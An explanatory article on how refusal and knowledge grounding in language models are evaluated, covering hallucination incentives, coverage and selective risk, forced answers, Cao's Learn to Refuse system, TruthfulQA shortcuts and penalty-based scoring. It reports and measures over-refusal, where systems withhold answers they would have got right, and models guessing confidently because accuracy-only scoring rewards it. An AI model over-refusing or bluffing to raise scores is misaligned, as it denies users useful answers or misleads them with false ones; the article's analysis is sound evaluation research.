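# How refusal and knowledge grounding in language models are evaluated

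## What do controllability and reliability mean for a system that may refuse to answer?

A large language model is a computer program that learns from a large amount of text to predict which word comes next. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on these models. People use them to look up facts, but some of the answers are false, though they read as fluently as the true ones. Researchers call these false answers hallucinations.

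A developer can let the system refuse, so that it replies "I don't know" when it lacks the knowledge or evidence to answer (many papers call this abstention). A developer can also ground the system by requiring it to base its answers on supplied or retrieved text instead of what the model learned in training. Either remedy changes how often the system answers as well as how often it is wrong, so counting right answers is not enough to test it.

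### Why models answer wrongly with confidence

In November 2025 Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, asked three chatbots what PGGB stands for. ChatGPT offered "Polynomial Gaussian Gradient Bandwidth", Claude named an investment fund, and DeepSeek came up with a buying group. None of the three replied that it did not know. (The letters belong to the Production Guild of Great Britain.)

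The explanation has two parts. The first concerns pretraining, when a model learns to imitate its training text. A model can learn the rules of spelling from examples, but birthdays follow no rule, so it cannot infer one it never saw. Yet the text it imitates contains many sentences that state birthdays confidently.

The proof works by turning the text generator into a classifier. Take a set of plausible statements, of which $|V|$ are valid and $|E|$ are false, and label a statement "valid" whenever the model gives it a probability above $1/|E|$. Now try this rule on an even mix of true training statements and false ones drawn at random, and call its error rate $\mathrm{err}_{\mathrm{iiv}}$ (for "is it valid"). The share of false statements in what the model generates then obeys

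$$\mathrm{err} \ge 2\,\mathrm{err}_{\mathrm{iiv}} - \frac{|V|}{|E|} - \delta,$$

where $\delta$ is the gap between the probability that the model gives to the statements above the threshold and the probability they have in the training text. Each person has 364 false birthdays and one true one, so the middle term is tiny, and ordinary pretraining pushes $\delta$ toward zero. For birthdays absent from the training text the classifier does about as well as a coin toss. That puts $\mathrm{err}_{\mathrm{iiv}}$ near one half, and the bound on false statements near 1.

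In a simplified setting, Kalai and colleagues show that the hallucination rate after pretraining should be at least roughly the share of training facts that appear exactly once. If 20% of birthday facts appear once, the model should get at least 20% of birthday facts wrong. The result relies on Alan Turing's estimate that the share of facts appearing once in a sample approximates the chance that the next fact drawn is not in the sample.

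All this applies to a model that imitates its training text faithfully, but a finished product need not hallucinate. *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, an earlier preprint by Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), gives the example of a system with a calculator and a database of questions and answers. The system answers what these cover and otherwise outputs "I don't know", so it never hallucinates, but it answers almost none of the questions a person might want to ask.

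The second part of the explanation is that most tests of language models give a point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or a refusal. Under this scoring, even guessing someone's birthday is better than refusing, because the guess has a 1 in 365 chance of earning a point. Developers choose data, training methods and finished models partly by such scores, so they end up favoring models that guess. The evidence offered, a review of popular tests and some experiments on finished models, makes a good case that guessing raises scores. It is harder to tell how much of the guessing in today's chatbots comes from scoring.

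Telling a model to answer only if it knows may not be enough to prevent errors. In the 2025 preprint, DeepSeek-V3 was given that instruction and asked for Kalai's birthday three times, and it gave three different wrong dates. Not every error comes from a gap in knowledge. When asked how many Ds are in DEEPSEEK, the same model answered 2 or 3 in all ten trials. A library of checked facts would help little with that question, but a refusal would still have prevented the error.

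### Which refusals count

Chatbots also refuse requests that could do harm, and the literature often uses one word for both behaviors. *Know Your Limits*, a survey by Wen, Yao and colleagues (2025), defines abstention as the refusal to answer a query and sorts the reasons for it into three groups. The first concerns the query, which may be ambiguous, lack needed context, or ask for something nobody could know. The second concerns the model, which is likely to get the answer wrong. The third concerns human values, as when an answer would endanger someone's safety or privacy.

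The survey represents each group by a score between 0 and 1: $a$ for how answerable the query is, $c$ for the model's confidence in its answer, and $h$ for how well the query and answer align with human values. In the 2024 preprint, the system refuses whenever any score falls below its own threshold. In the published version, the system refuses fully when any score is zero and partially at intermediate scores.

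Only the first two groups, refusals for lack of knowledge or evidence, are relevant here. A system can be strict about these and lax about refusing risky questions, or the reverse. Cao (2023) observed in *Learn to Refuse* that ChatGPT at the time attempted every question except some risky ones. A refusal rate that combined both kinds would have made it look more careful about facts than it was.

The two can be hard to tell apart, since "I can't help with that" could express either. The grader (the person, rule or model that labels each response) therefore has to look at the reason for a refusal as well as the refusal itself. Hedged replies are also hard to label. Wen and colleagues class a reply as partial abstention if the model declines to answer and then suggests what the answer might be. The definitions below assume that a grader can mark every response as right, wrong or refused, which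 is reasonable for short factual questions with one correct answer but much less so for a page of advice.

### Reliability and the four outcomes

Reliability here means the correctness of the answers a system gives. Refusals don't count against it. This is useful, but it also means that a system can be perfectly reliable while refusing most questions, as a database with a calculator would be. Reliability therefore needs to be reported alongside how much the system answers.

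This section uses an invented example. A system that always answers gets 60 of 100 questions right and 40 wrong. Its developer then makes a cautious version that differs only in that it may refuse to answer. The cautious version answers 70 of the same questions, getting 52 right and 18 wrong. It refuses the other 30, of which the first version got 22 wrong and 8 right.

| | The system's answer is (or would be) right | The system's answer is (or would be) wrong |
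|---|---|---|
| **It answers** | 52 right answers | 18 wrong answers |
| **It refuses** | 8 right answers lost | 22 errors prevented |

These cells are the four possible outcomes. The bottom left cell is over-refusal, where the system refuses a question it would have answered correctly.

Coverage is the share of all questions that the system answers, here 70/100, or 70%. Selective risk is the share of those answers that are wrong, here 18/70, or 25.7%. The system that always answers has 100% coverage and 40% selective risk, so the cautious version is more reliable by the definition above. But its accuracy over all 100 questions has dropped from 60% to 52%, and anyone who looked only at accuracy would conclude that the developer had made the system worse.

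Comparing the cautious version with random refusal shows whether it picked its refusals well or merely answered less. Suppose the system had refused 30 questions chosen at random. On average, it would have gotten 18 of them right and 12 wrong, which leaves 42 right answers and 28 wrong ones among the other 70. Expected selective risk is 28/70, or 40%, the same as before. The number of wrong answers still falls from 40 to 28, a 30% drop. A developer who reports only that drop may have a system that chooses its refusals no better than chance.

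In the best case for this example, all 30 refusals would replace wrong answers, leaving 10 errors among 70 answers, a selective risk of 14.3%. In the worst case, all 30 would replace right answers, and the risk would be 40/70, or 57.1%. The cautious version's risk at 70% coverage is 25.7%, a bit more than halfway from the risk expected with random refusals to the best case.

OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), a blog post that accompanied the preprint, reports results for two of the company's models on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions. The older model, o4-mini, got 24% right and 75% wrong and refused 1%. The newer one, gpt-5-thinking-mini, got 22% right and 26% wrong and refused 52%. The older model's accuracy is two points higher, but its selective risk is about 76% (75/99) at 99% coverage, compared with about 54% (26/48) at 48% coverage for the newer model.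 Neither comparison shows which model is better at choosing which questions to answer, because the two models answer such different shares of them.

### Forced answers

Unlike the table for the invented example, the three percentages for gpt-5-thinking-mini don't show how many of its refusals prevented an error and how many lost a right answer. Both kinds of refusal appear as "I don't know" in the log of an ordinary test.

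To tell whether a refusal prevented an error or was an over-refusal, an evaluator needs a forced answer, which is the answer a system gives when it is not allowed to refuse. Pan, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Can LLMs Refuse Questions They Do Not Know?*, obtain forced answers in two passes. In the first, the model may answer or refuse. In the second, they ask only the refused questions again, with a new instruction that removes the option to refuse, and grade the answers. A refusal prevented an error if the forced answer is wrong, and was an over-refusal if it is right.

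On SimpleQA, GPT-5-mini became more accurate than o4-mini when Kalai and colleagues stated in the prompt how answers would be scored. GPT-5-mini had often refused before, and some of those refusals had probably withheld correct answers.

*Don't Hallucinate, Abstain* (Feng, Shi and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes three things it could mean for a model not to know something: the knowledge is missing from its training data, the knowledge is missing from its parameters, or the answer it would produce is wrong. The paper adopts the third definition because users deal with the text a model generates, not with its parameters or data. This seems right for evaluation, and it can be checked, though it means that a lucky guess counts as knowledge.

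Defining "should refuse" to mean that the forced answer is wrong also reduces the number of cells needed to classify responses. Wen and colleagues use a table with five cells because humans label in advance whether the model should refuse each question, so a wrong answer can fall on either side of the label. Under the simpler definition, the system should have withheld every wrong answer, which leaves only the four cells above.

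In a real test, forced answers would give only estimates of the 8 and the 22 in the example. Pan and colleagues ran their models with some randomness in word choice, as is usual, so a model might get a refused question right on one run and wrong on the next. The changed instruction may also affect the answer.

If a question has no right answer, refusing is the only correct response. *Comparative assessment of large language models for microbial phenotype assignment* (2026) describes a test of this kind that gave 57 models the names of 200 invented species and explicitly allowed them to reply "NA". In 33.6% of replies, the models still sorted the invented species into a knowledge group as if it were real, with rates ranging from 0.5% for the best model to 92% for the worst. But a system that replied "NA" to everything would get a perfect score, so this kind of test can't detect over-refusal.

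### Two senses of control

An operator, the person or firm that runs the system, may want control over two quite different things.

An operator can control how cautiously the system answers, usually by setting a confidence threshold, a score below which the system withholds its answer. The score may come from the probabilities that the model assigns to its own words, or from prompting the model to estimate how likely its answer is to be correct. Feng and colleagues set the threshold using questions with known answers, choosing the value that minimizes the total of right answers withheld and wrong answers given. In the running example, that total is 40 for the system that always answers and 26 for the cautious one (8 withheld and 18 wrong). This rule treats both mistakes as equally bad. An operator in a pharmacy would presumably not accept that, and could attach a larger penalty to wrong answers.

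Each threshold setting yields one pair of coverage and selective risk, called an operating point, and moving the threshold traces out a risk–coverage curve. For the threshold to be useful, selective risk should fall as coverage falls. Pan and colleagues warn that prompting a model to be cautious can make it refuse more often without making it any better at choosing what to refuse. In the extreme case, the system refuses at random, and the answers that remain will still be wrong 40% of the time, however often it refuses.

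An operator may also want to control the knowledge the system uses, by deciding what goes into it and tracing answers back to their sources. Cao does this with a knowledge base separate from the model. It starts empty, and either people add statements they have verified or the model adds its own statements, each with a confidence score. Cao prompts the model to use only this knowledge base, and each answer comes with the entries that support it. An operator who finds a wrong answer can then look for the entry behind it and correct it, which is hard to do with a fact stored across a model's parameters. How much control this gives depends on whether the model ignores what it learned in training, which prompting does not guarantee.

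A system can offer either kind of control without the other. A threshold on the model's own probabilities lets an operator adjust how readily the system refuses, but doesn't show where its answers come from. A search-backed chatbot can show its sources and still answer every question. Cao combines the two kinds of control by having the system refuse when no entry in its knowledge base matches the question closely enough, with a human setting the threshold for a match. An operator who adds entries therefore also changes which questions the system refuses, even if the threshold stays the same.

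## What did an early system combining refusal with a knowledge base show?

Cao's system, Learn to Refuse (L2R), combined refusal with grounding. It dates from 2023, though Cao published the final paper in November 2024. It ran mainly on GPT-3.5, then the model behind ChatGPT. Current models are far stronger, so L2R's scores matter less now than where its gains came from. The paper gives enough figures to work that out roughly.

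### How L2R decides whether to answer

L2R's knowledge base starts empty, and each entry added to it holds a single fact. Entries that a person adds get a confidence of 1. Cao generates the other entries with three GPT-3.5 prompts. The first has the model invent questions, the second has it answer them and rate its confidence in each answer between 0 and 1, and the third has it rewrite each question and answer as a statement.

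For the main test, Cao replaced the invented questions with those from TruthfulQA, the benchmark later used to test L2R. GPT-3.5 answered them without seeing the benchmark's answers, which produced 817 entries. These include the claims that 91 is not a prime number (confidence 1.0) and that Lima, Peru, is the city that is "cloudy literally all the time" (confidence 0.9). The second claim is false because no city is always cloudy.

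L2R retrieves the four entries closest in meaning to a user's question. To find them, it turns the question and every entry into lists of numbers, called embeddings, and measures the distance between the question's embedding and each entry's. GPT-3.5 then gets the question and the four entries, with a prompt that includes three instructions to answer solely from the knowledge provided.

The same prompt tells GPT-3.5 to decline if the entries don't cover the question. Cao calls this soft refusal, and it depends entirely on the model's judgment. Hard refusal is a calculation outside the model. If $S_j$ is the distance of entry $j$ from the question and $C_j$ is the confidence stored with it, L2R lets the question through only if

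$$\min_{1 \le j \le 4} \frac{S_j}{C_j} < 0.75.$$

Dividing by the confidence means a low-confidence entry has to match the question more closely than a high-confidence one. L2R answers only if the question passes both checks.

Cao gives two examples of the calculation. For a question about what the letters in "NIKE" originally stood for, the closest entry had a distance of 0.257 and a confidence of 0.8. The ratio is 0.32, so the question passed. For "What's one thing that only human beings can do?", the best entry had a distance of 0.646 and a confidence of 0.7. The ratio is 0.92, so L2R refused, though it would have answered based on distance alone. The refusal prevented an error, because GPT-3.5 had already chosen "Only human beings can make art", which is wrong according to the benchmark. The error came from the knowledge base, where the entry says that only humans create art.

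### The TruthfulQA results as counts

Lin, Hilton and Evans (2021), in *TruthfulQA*, wrote 817 questions, such as what happens if you crack your knuckles a lot, that some people answer falsely because of a common misconception. Cao's main results come from a multiple-choice version in which exactly one option is right. Each question has 2 to 13 options, and random guessing would score 22.6%, according to *Scaling Language Models* (2021), a paper on the Gopher model.

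Cao reports how many questions each system answered and what percentage of those answers were right. Multiplying the two gives the counts below. "Retrieval" means GPT-3.5 also received text from the opening summaries of Wikipedia articles.

| System | Answered | Accuracy of answers | Right | Wrong | Refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain GPT-3.5 | 817 | 46.6% | 381 | 436 | 0 |
| Retrieval | 817 | 53.7% | 439 | 378 | 0 |
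| Retrieval plus soft refusal | 530 | 55.1% | 292 | 238 | 287 |
| L2R | 654 | 65.1% | 426 | 228 | 163 |

L2R gave 208 fewer wrong answers and 45 more right ones than plain GPT-3.5, even though it refused a fifth of the questions. Refusing can only reduce the number of right answers, so something else in L2R must have improved the answers. Compared with retrieval, L2R gave 150 fewer wrong answers and 13 fewer right ones, which is a good tradeoff for almost any purpose.

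Soft refusal had a much smaller effect when Cao added it to retrieval, raising accuracy by 1.4 points. The system lost 147 right answers while avoiding 140 wrong ones. That is not clearly better than refusing 287 questions at random, which would have avoided about 133 wrong answers on average. Chance alone would produce a difference of at least 7 from that average, in either direction, roughly three times in ten. This comparison assumes that the new prompt left the remaining answers unchanged. If it changed some of them, the totals can't show how well the system chose which questions to refuse.

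The paper gives no uncertainty intervals. If the questions are treated as a random sample, the rough 95% intervals for accuracy are 61% to 69% for L2R and 43% to 50% for plain GPT-3.5, so the gap is hard to attribute to chance.

L2R gained far less on a version of TruthfulQA where several options can be true and the system must judge each one. Accuracy per option rose from 68.2% to 70.0%, and L2R refused 162 questions. Adding soft refusal to retrieval lowered accuracy from 67.1% to 66.2%. Cao suggests that L2R would need knowledge about every option to do well at this task, but its knowledge base had only one entry written for each question.

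### How much of the gain came from refusing

Cao also ran ablations, removing one component of L2R at a time. Without hard refusal, L2R answered 778 questions, 484 correctly and 294 incorrectly, for an accuracy of 62.2%. This version achieved most of full L2R's 18.5-point gain over plain GPT-3.5.

This version still refused 39 questions. If L2R had been forced to answer them, it would have scored 59.2% (484 out of 817) with all 39 answers wrong and 64.0% with all 39 right. Refusal therefore accounts for between 1 and 6 points of the gain, and the knowledge base and the prompts account for the rest.

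Restoring hard refusal adds 124 refusals, which prevent 66 wrong answers but also block 58 right ones. The same number of random refusals would have prevented about 47 wrong answers, a difference well outside what luck would produce. Still, hard refusal loses nearly one right answer for every error it prevents.

Soft refusal looks surprisingly effective here. Without it, L2R gives 426 right answers and 242 wrong ones. With it, L2R refuses 14 more questions, which reduces the wrong answers by 14 and leaves the right answers at 426. The sample is tiny, but the result contrasts with the 287 nearly random refusals in the Wikipedia system. Perhaps the Wikipedia summaries were often irrelevant to the question, so the model refused whether or not it would have chosen correctly.

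The knowledge base produced a large gain even though GPT-3.5 wrote every entry and no outside facts were added. Cao credits the form of the entries, since each one states a single fact plainly while a Wikipedia passage may contain many. But L2R's knowledge base also had an entry written for each test question, and Wikipedia did not. Another possible reason is that GPT-3.5 wrote the entries before it saw the tempting false options. Cao's comparison can't separate these explanations, which would require building the knowledge base without access to the test questions. That would also show how well L2R handles questions nobody anticipated, as a deployed system normally must.

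L2R has GPT-3.5 state its evidence and reasoning before it answers, which made the results worse in this test. Without this step, the system gave 452 right answers and 209 wrong ones, more right and fewer wrong than the full system. Cao kept the step because it lets a reader trace an answer back to the knowledge base.

### When the knowledge base contains the right answers

In a further test, called "gold knowledge", Cao stored the benchmark's own right answers in the knowledge base, each with a confidence of 1, and varied the share of questions whose answers were included. The comparison system used ordinary retrieval and answered every question. The last column of the table gives the penalty per error, measured in right answers, above which L2R scores higher than the comparison system.

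| Share of right answers supplied | L2R: right / wrong / refused | Retrieval: right / wrong | L2R is ahead if an error costs more than |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 / 0 / 817 | 381 / 436 | 0.87 |
| 25% | 166 / 12 / 639 | 529 / 288 | 1.32 |
| 50% | 316 / 33 / 468 | 598 / 219 | 1.52 |
| 75% | 482 / 34 / 301 | 650 / 167 | 1.26 |
| 100% | 613 / 45 / 159 | 690 / 127 | 0.94 |

With all the right answers supplied, L2R answered 658 questions with 93.2% accuracy and retrieval answered 817 with 84.5%. L2R therefore had 77 fewer right answers and 82 fewer wrong ones. If a right answer earns 1 point, a refusal earns 0 and an error costs $c$ points, L2R wins when

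$$613 - 45c > 690 - 127c, \qquad\text{so}\qquad c > \frac{77}{82} \approx 0.94.$$

If a right answer adds one point and an error subtracts one, L2R scores 568 and the system that always answers scores 563, a gap too small to separate them on 817 questions. Someone who needs to avoid errors, as in medicine, would clearly prefer L2R. Someone looking for ideas to check later would probably prefer the system that always answers. The top row shows why such a win should be read cautiously. L2R has an empty knowledge base there and refuses every question, yet it still beats plain GPT-3.5 once an error subtracts more than 0.87 points.

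L2R's coverage rose with the share of right answers in its knowledge base. It answered 22% of the questions with a quarter of the right answers, 43% with half, 63% with three quarters and 81% with all of them. Its accuracy stayed above 90% throughout. This is fairly good evidence that an operator could control which questions L2R answers by adding or withholding knowledge. Even with the full knowledge base, 45 errors remained. Cao suspects the retrieval step, which searches with the whole question and can miss the right entry.

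For the full base, Cao also reports a refusal precision of 73.4%, meaning that 73.4% of the answers to refused questions were wrong. This implies that the 159 refusals prevented about 117 errors and lost 42 right answers. (No whole number out of 159 gives exactly 73.4%, so the figure may rest on a slightly different set.) The paper does not say which system produced the answers to the refused questions, so the precision is hard to judge. If L2R produced them with the right answers in its base, it would have been wrong on only about 20% of all questions, and 73.4% would be excellent. If plain GPT-3.5 produced them, refusing at random would already give a precision of 53.4%.

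The multiple-choice format also affects refusal precision. Random guessing on the refused questions would be wrong about 77% of the time if they had the usual number of options. A refusal precision in the seventies could therefore mean that L2R mostly refused questions on which the model could do no better than guess.

### Medical and everyday questions

L2R did much worse on MedQA, a set of 1,273 questions from medical exams. Plain GPT-3.5 got 51.2% right. L2R answered only 451 questions and got 52.8% of those right, a gain well within sampling error. Compared with GPT-3.5, it gave 408 fewer wrong answers but also 414 fewer right ones. Refusing the same number of questions at random would have avoided about 401 wrong answers.

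Cao's explanation is that GPT-3.5 didn't know enough medicine to write a useful knowledge base. To test this, Cao added sentences from medical textbooks. L2R then answered 776 questions with 53.2% accuracy, while GPT-3.5 with retrieval from the same textbooks got 50.9% on all of them. The textbooks helped L2R mostly by letting it answer more. (The paper's text puts the gain without textbooks at 0.4 points, but the table of results gives 1.6.)

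On CommonsenseQA, a set of everyday reasoning questions, L2R raised accuracy from 69.8% to 75.6% by refusing 288 of 1,221 questions. It gave 141 fewer wrong answers, compared with 87 expected from random refusal, but also 147 fewer right ones. When Cao built L2R on Llama 2, an open model from Meta, it refused 656 of the same questions, but accuracy rose only from 73.2% to 73.6%. It gave 178 fewer wrong answers, compared with about 176 expected from random refusal. A refusal rule that works for one model can therefore be little better than random refusal for another.

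### A demonstration with three facts

Cao also gave L2R a knowledge base of three facts: Leonardo da Vinci painted the Mona Lisa, the capital of the United States is Washington, D.C., and DeepMind was founded in 2010. L2R answered five of Cao's nine questions, including whether DeepMind was founded in 2018 ("False") and what happened in 2010. It refused to answer the other four, which were where Leonardo was born, what the capital of China is, where DeepMind is, and when OpenAI was founded.

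GPT-3.5 could almost certainly have named the capital of China, and could probably have answered the other three questions. These refusals would count as over-refusals if they were judged against forced answers from the unrestricted model, but they are correct for an operator who wants the system to use only approved facts. The demonstration illustrates the difference between the two kinds of control and shows that a prompt and a threshold can sometimes keep a model from using facts it learned in training.

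Nine questions chosen by the system's developer can't show how often this works. All three facts were also true, so most of L2R's answers would have been the same if GPT-3.5 had answered from its training instead of the knowledge base. A harder check would be to store a false date for DeepMind's founding and see which date the system gives.

### Shortcuts in TruthfulQA

L2R's main results also depend on how well TruthfulQA measures what a model knows. Lin and colleagues designed it mainly for models that write their own answers. They count "No comment" as truthful, so they also score whether an answer is informative. To make the test hard, they removed questions that GPT-3, a predecessor of Cao's model, consistently got right, which left 437. They then wrote 380 more with that experience in mind. Wrong answers are therefore probably more common than on ordinary questions, so refusal can prevent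 more errors.

Some of the reference answers are also disputable. Two outside researchers who checked samples of the questions disagreed with 6% to 7% of the reference answers, though Lin and colleagues suspect that some of these disagreements were the researchers' own mistakes. Seven percent of the 817 questions is about 57, not far below the 66 errors that hard refusal prevented.

A bigger problem is that the options can give away the answer. The NIKE question has four options: the letters stood for nothing, for "just do it", for "National Indian Knitting Enterprises", or again for "Just do it". Only one option can be right, so a guesser can rule out both versions of "just do it" and has an even chance with the other two. In *Gaming TruthfulQA*, the researcher Alex Turner (TurnTrout, 2025) calculated that a simple procedure using such tricks could in theory score 79.6% without seeing the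 questions. L2R, which could see the questions, scored 65.1%.

The benchmark's creators replied in *New improved multiple choice TruthfulQA*. Their original method scored each option separately, by the probability the model assigned to it, so the model never saw the options together. The tricks became possible when others began showing all the options at once, as Cao did. The reply recommends a new version with one right and one wrong option per question. It also argues that past scores are probably valid, because nearly all models did better on the new version, so the extra options can't have helped much.

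Guessing is also easier with two options, which weakens that argument. A model that can answer half the questions and guesses on the rest would score 75% on the new version and about 61% on the old one. Even if shortcuts added several points to its score on the old version, it would still score lower there.

The new version also has shortcuts. *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation* (Chandak, Goel and colleagues, 2025) reports that a small language model, trained on half of the questions but shown only the two options, picked the right option 83% of the time on the other half. *Judging by the Cover* (Namjoo, Ogasawara and colleagues, 2026) reports 68.9% accuracy in telling right answers from wrong ones using only six features of the wording, such as length, hedging and the number of negations. Its project page reports that 25% of the true answers open with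 a negation, compared with 6% of the false ones. The paper notes that some of this is due to the subject matter, since "no" is often the right reply to a question about a misconception.

We can't tell from these figures how much L2R gained from shortcuts. The classifiers learned from TruthfulQA's answers, but Cao gave GPT-3.5 no such training. Chandak and colleagues also point out that a model that could use a shortcut doesn't necessarily do so when it can read the question. A model can also reach the right answer without the question through sound reasoning. *BenchMarker* (2026), a toolkit for finding flaws in multiple-choice tests, gives the example of a list with Styrofoam plates, motor oil, medicine and a soda can. A model may work out that the question is probably about recycling and choose the can.

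Plain GPT-3.5 and L2R saw the same options, so shortcuts could have raised both scores without changing the gap between them. But L2R's answer to the NIKE question shows why its score is hard to interpret. The entry it retrieved said that the letters originally stood for the Greek goddess of victory. L2R gave this as its evidence, repeated it as its reason, and then chose the option saying that the letters "did not originally stand for anything". The benchmark's answer key marks that option as correct, although the evidence, taken literally, contradicts it. GPT-3.5 may have remembered the answer or ruled out the other options, and the benchmark scores such an answer the same as one based on the knowledge base.

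## How should a wrong answer be weighed against no answer?

When Cao supplied all the right answers, L2R scored higher than ordinary retrieval only if the penalty for a wrong answer was more than 0.94 of the credit for a right one. Most comparisons between a cautious system and one that always answers depend on the size of this penalty. A benchmark that ranks systems by a single number has to set one, whether or not its designers state it.

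### The confidence at which answering pays

Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, a refusal earns 0 and a wrong answer loses $L$ points, where $L$ is the error penalty. If an answer has probability $p$ of being right, giving it earns on average

$$p \cdot 1 - (1-p)\cdot L$$

points, while refusing earns nothing. Answering therefore pays only when $p(1+L) > L$, or

$$p > t = \frac{L}{1+L}.$$

Each penalty corresponds to one confidence threshold $t$, and $L = t/(1-t)$ converts the threshold back into a penalty.

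| Error penalty $L$ | Threshold $t$ | When answering pays |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | Always |
| 1 | 0.5 | When the answer is more likely right than wrong |
| 3 | 0.75 | When the odds of being right are better than 3 to 1 |
| 9 | 0.9 | When the odds of being right are better than 9 to 1 |

The idea is much older than language models. Kalai and colleagues credit C. K. Chow's 1970 paper on the tradeoff between errors and rejections in recognition systems, and note that many exams for people also deduct points for wrong answers. A blind guess on a question with five options is right one time in five, so $t$ can be set to 0.2. This gives a penalty of 0.25 points, at which blind guessing gains nothing on average. On Cao's main test, where random guessing would score 22.6%, the same reasoning gives a penalty of about 0.29.

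An examiner can get the same effect by rewarding refusals. If a right answer earns 1, a refusal earns $t$ and a wrong answer earns 0, subtracting $t$ from every score and dividing by $1-t$ gives 1, 0 and $-L$. Kalai and colleagues prefer this form because it is easier to understand. If refusing earns 75% credit, it's best to answer only when more than 75% sure.

Giving refusals a score of 0 may seem to assume that they do no harm, but the formula also works when they do. Say a refusal costs $r$ points and an error costs $L$. Adding $r$ to every score and dividing by $1+r$ leaves the ranking of systems unchanged, makes a refusal worth 0 again and turns the penalty into

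$$L' = \frac{L-r}{1+r}.$$

For example, if a right answer scores 1, a refusal −0.5 and an error −2, then an error scores 1.5 less than a refusal and a right answer scores 1.5 more, so the effective penalty is 1.5/1.5, or 1. Any scoring that ranks right answers highest and wrong answers lowest reduces to a single penalty in this way. Kalai and colleagues note that OpenAI's public guidelines for its models rank right answers above refusals and refusals above wrong answers but give no numbers. Any penalty above zero produces that ranking, so the guidelines don't determine how large the penalty should be.

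The threshold helps only a system that can estimate $p$ well. Suppose a system gives each answer in a group a 90% chance of being right, but only 60% of them are. With a penalty of 3, it will give those answers and lose an average of 0.6 points on each (0.6 − 0.4 × 3). A penalized score therefore depends on how well a system estimates $p$, as well as on how many questions it can answer correctly.

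### What common scores charge for an error

Plain accuracy gives wrong answers a penalty of 0, so they count the same as refusals. A score that subtracts the number of wrong answers from the number of right ones gives each wrong answer a penalty of 1. According to Kalai and colleagues, Anthropic used this measure in its report on Claude Opus 4.6 and called it "net score".

In the example with 100 questions, the cautious version (52 right, 18 wrong) scores higher than the system that always answers (60 right, 40 wrong) when

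$$52 - 18L > 60 - 40L, \qquad\text{so}\qquad L > \frac{8}{22} \approx 0.36.$$

Refusing the 30 questions lost 8 right answers and prevented 22 errors. The system would have gotten 26.7% of them right, which is also the threshold $t$ for a penalty of about 0.36. In general, refusing a group of questions raises the score if the share the system would have gotten right is below $t$.

The next table adds two systems for comparison, one that refuses 30 questions at random (42 right and 28 wrong on average) and one that refuses everything.

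| Penalty | Always answers | Cautious version | Refuses 30 at random | Refuses everything |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60 | 52 | 42 | 0 |
| 1 | 20 | 34 | 14 | 0 |
| 3 | −60 | −2 | −42 | 0 |
| 9 | −300 | −110 | −210 | 0 |

With a penalty of 1, refusing at random lowers the score from 20 to 14, while the cautious version's refusals raise it to 34. With a penalty of 3, even random refusals raise the score, because breaking even takes 75% correct answers and the system gets only 60% right. Random refusals help whenever the penalty exceeds 1.5, so above that point a system can outscore the one that always answers without having chosen its refusals well. Once the penalty exceeds 52/18, or about 2.9, refusing every question scores higher than even the cautious version.

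SimpleQA's F-score has no fixed penalty. It is the harmonic mean of two accuracies, one over all questions and one over the questions the system answered. With $c$ right answers among $A$ answers to $N$ questions, it simplifies to

$$F = \frac{2c}{A+N}.$$

The system that always answers scores 60.0% and the cautious version 61.2%. Random refusal scores 49.4%, and refusing everything scores 0.

The price of an error follows from looking at one more answer. An answer with probability $p$ of being right adds $p$ to the expected number of right answers and 1 to $A$, which raises the F-score only if

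$$p > \frac{c}{A+N} = \frac{F}{2}.$$

Under the F-score, the threshold for answering is half the system's own score, which corresponds to a penalty of $F/(2-F)$ per error. The penalty is effectively 0.43 for a system scoring 60% and 0.11 for one scoring 20%, and it never exceeds 1. The F-score therefore penalizes systems with different scores differently on the same test, and it discourages guessing least in the systems that score lowest.

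### Three rates with the same name

Developers and benchmark designers also report a "hallucination rate", but they divide the number of errors by different totals. The cautious version's 18 errors are 18% of all 100 questions, 25.7% of the 70 it answered, and 37.5% of the 48 it did not answer correctly (18 errors and 30 refusals).

| System | Errors as a share of questions | Errors as a share of answers | Errors as a share of misses |
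|---|---|---|---|
| Always answers | 40% | 40% | 100% |
| Cautious version | 18% | 25.7% | 37.5% |
| Refuses 30 at random | 28% | 40% | 48.3% |
| Cautious version, withholding 20 more right answers | 18% | 36% | 26.5% |

An operator can use the share of all questions answered wrongly to estimate how many false answers to expect from a given amount of use. Selective risk, the share of given answers that are wrong, helps a user judge how far to trust an answer. Among the questions a system doesn't answer correctly, the share it answers wrongly instead of declining is meant to measure how often it guesses when it doesn't know.

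In the last row of the table, the cautious version refuses 20 more questions that it would have gotten right. It makes just as many errors, so errors stay at 18% of questions and rise to 36% of answers. But they fall from 37.5% to 26.5% of misses (errors plus refusals), so the system looks more honest on this measure even though it is less useful. Conversely, replacing a refusal with a right answer raises this percentage for any system that has made an error. If a system never refuses and gets 99 of 100 questions right, errors make up 100% of its misses.

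The main problem with the share of misses is that it counts over-refusals as questions the system didn't know. Forcing the system to answer every question would fix this by showing which refused questions it could have answered correctly. The cautious version can't correctly answer 40 of the questions (the 18 it got wrong and the 22 where refusing prevented an error), and it answered 18 of those, or 45%. Its share of misses is lower, at 37.5% (18 of 48), because the total also includes the 8 over-refusals.

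### AA-Omniscience

*AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) presents a benchmark from Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models. It reports accuracy, wrong answers as a share of the questions a model didn't answer correctly, and right answers minus wrong ones. The first version had 6,000 questions on 42 topics in six fields: business, law, health, software engineering, the humanities and social sciences, and science, engineering and mathematics. GPT-5 wrote the questions from authoritative sources, and an automated process then removed or rewrote any that were ambiguous or too easy.

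Models answer without search or other tools. The prompt instructs them to give only the answer, and to admit it if they don't know, since that is better than a wrong answer. Another model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, grades each response as correct, partially correct, incorrect or not attempted. For a question about the heat content of coal coke to one decimal place, "24.8" is correct, "25" is partially correct and "28.0" is incorrect. Under the grading instructions, a response that admits not knowing and then suggests two candidates counts as not attempted, even if one candidate is right.

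With $c$ correct, $p$ partially correct, $i$ incorrect and $a$ not attempted, the headline score (the Omniscience Index) and the hallucination rate are

$$\mathrm{OI} = 100 \cdot \frac{c-i}{c+p+i+a}, \qquad \text{hallucination rate} = \frac{i}{p+i+a}.$$

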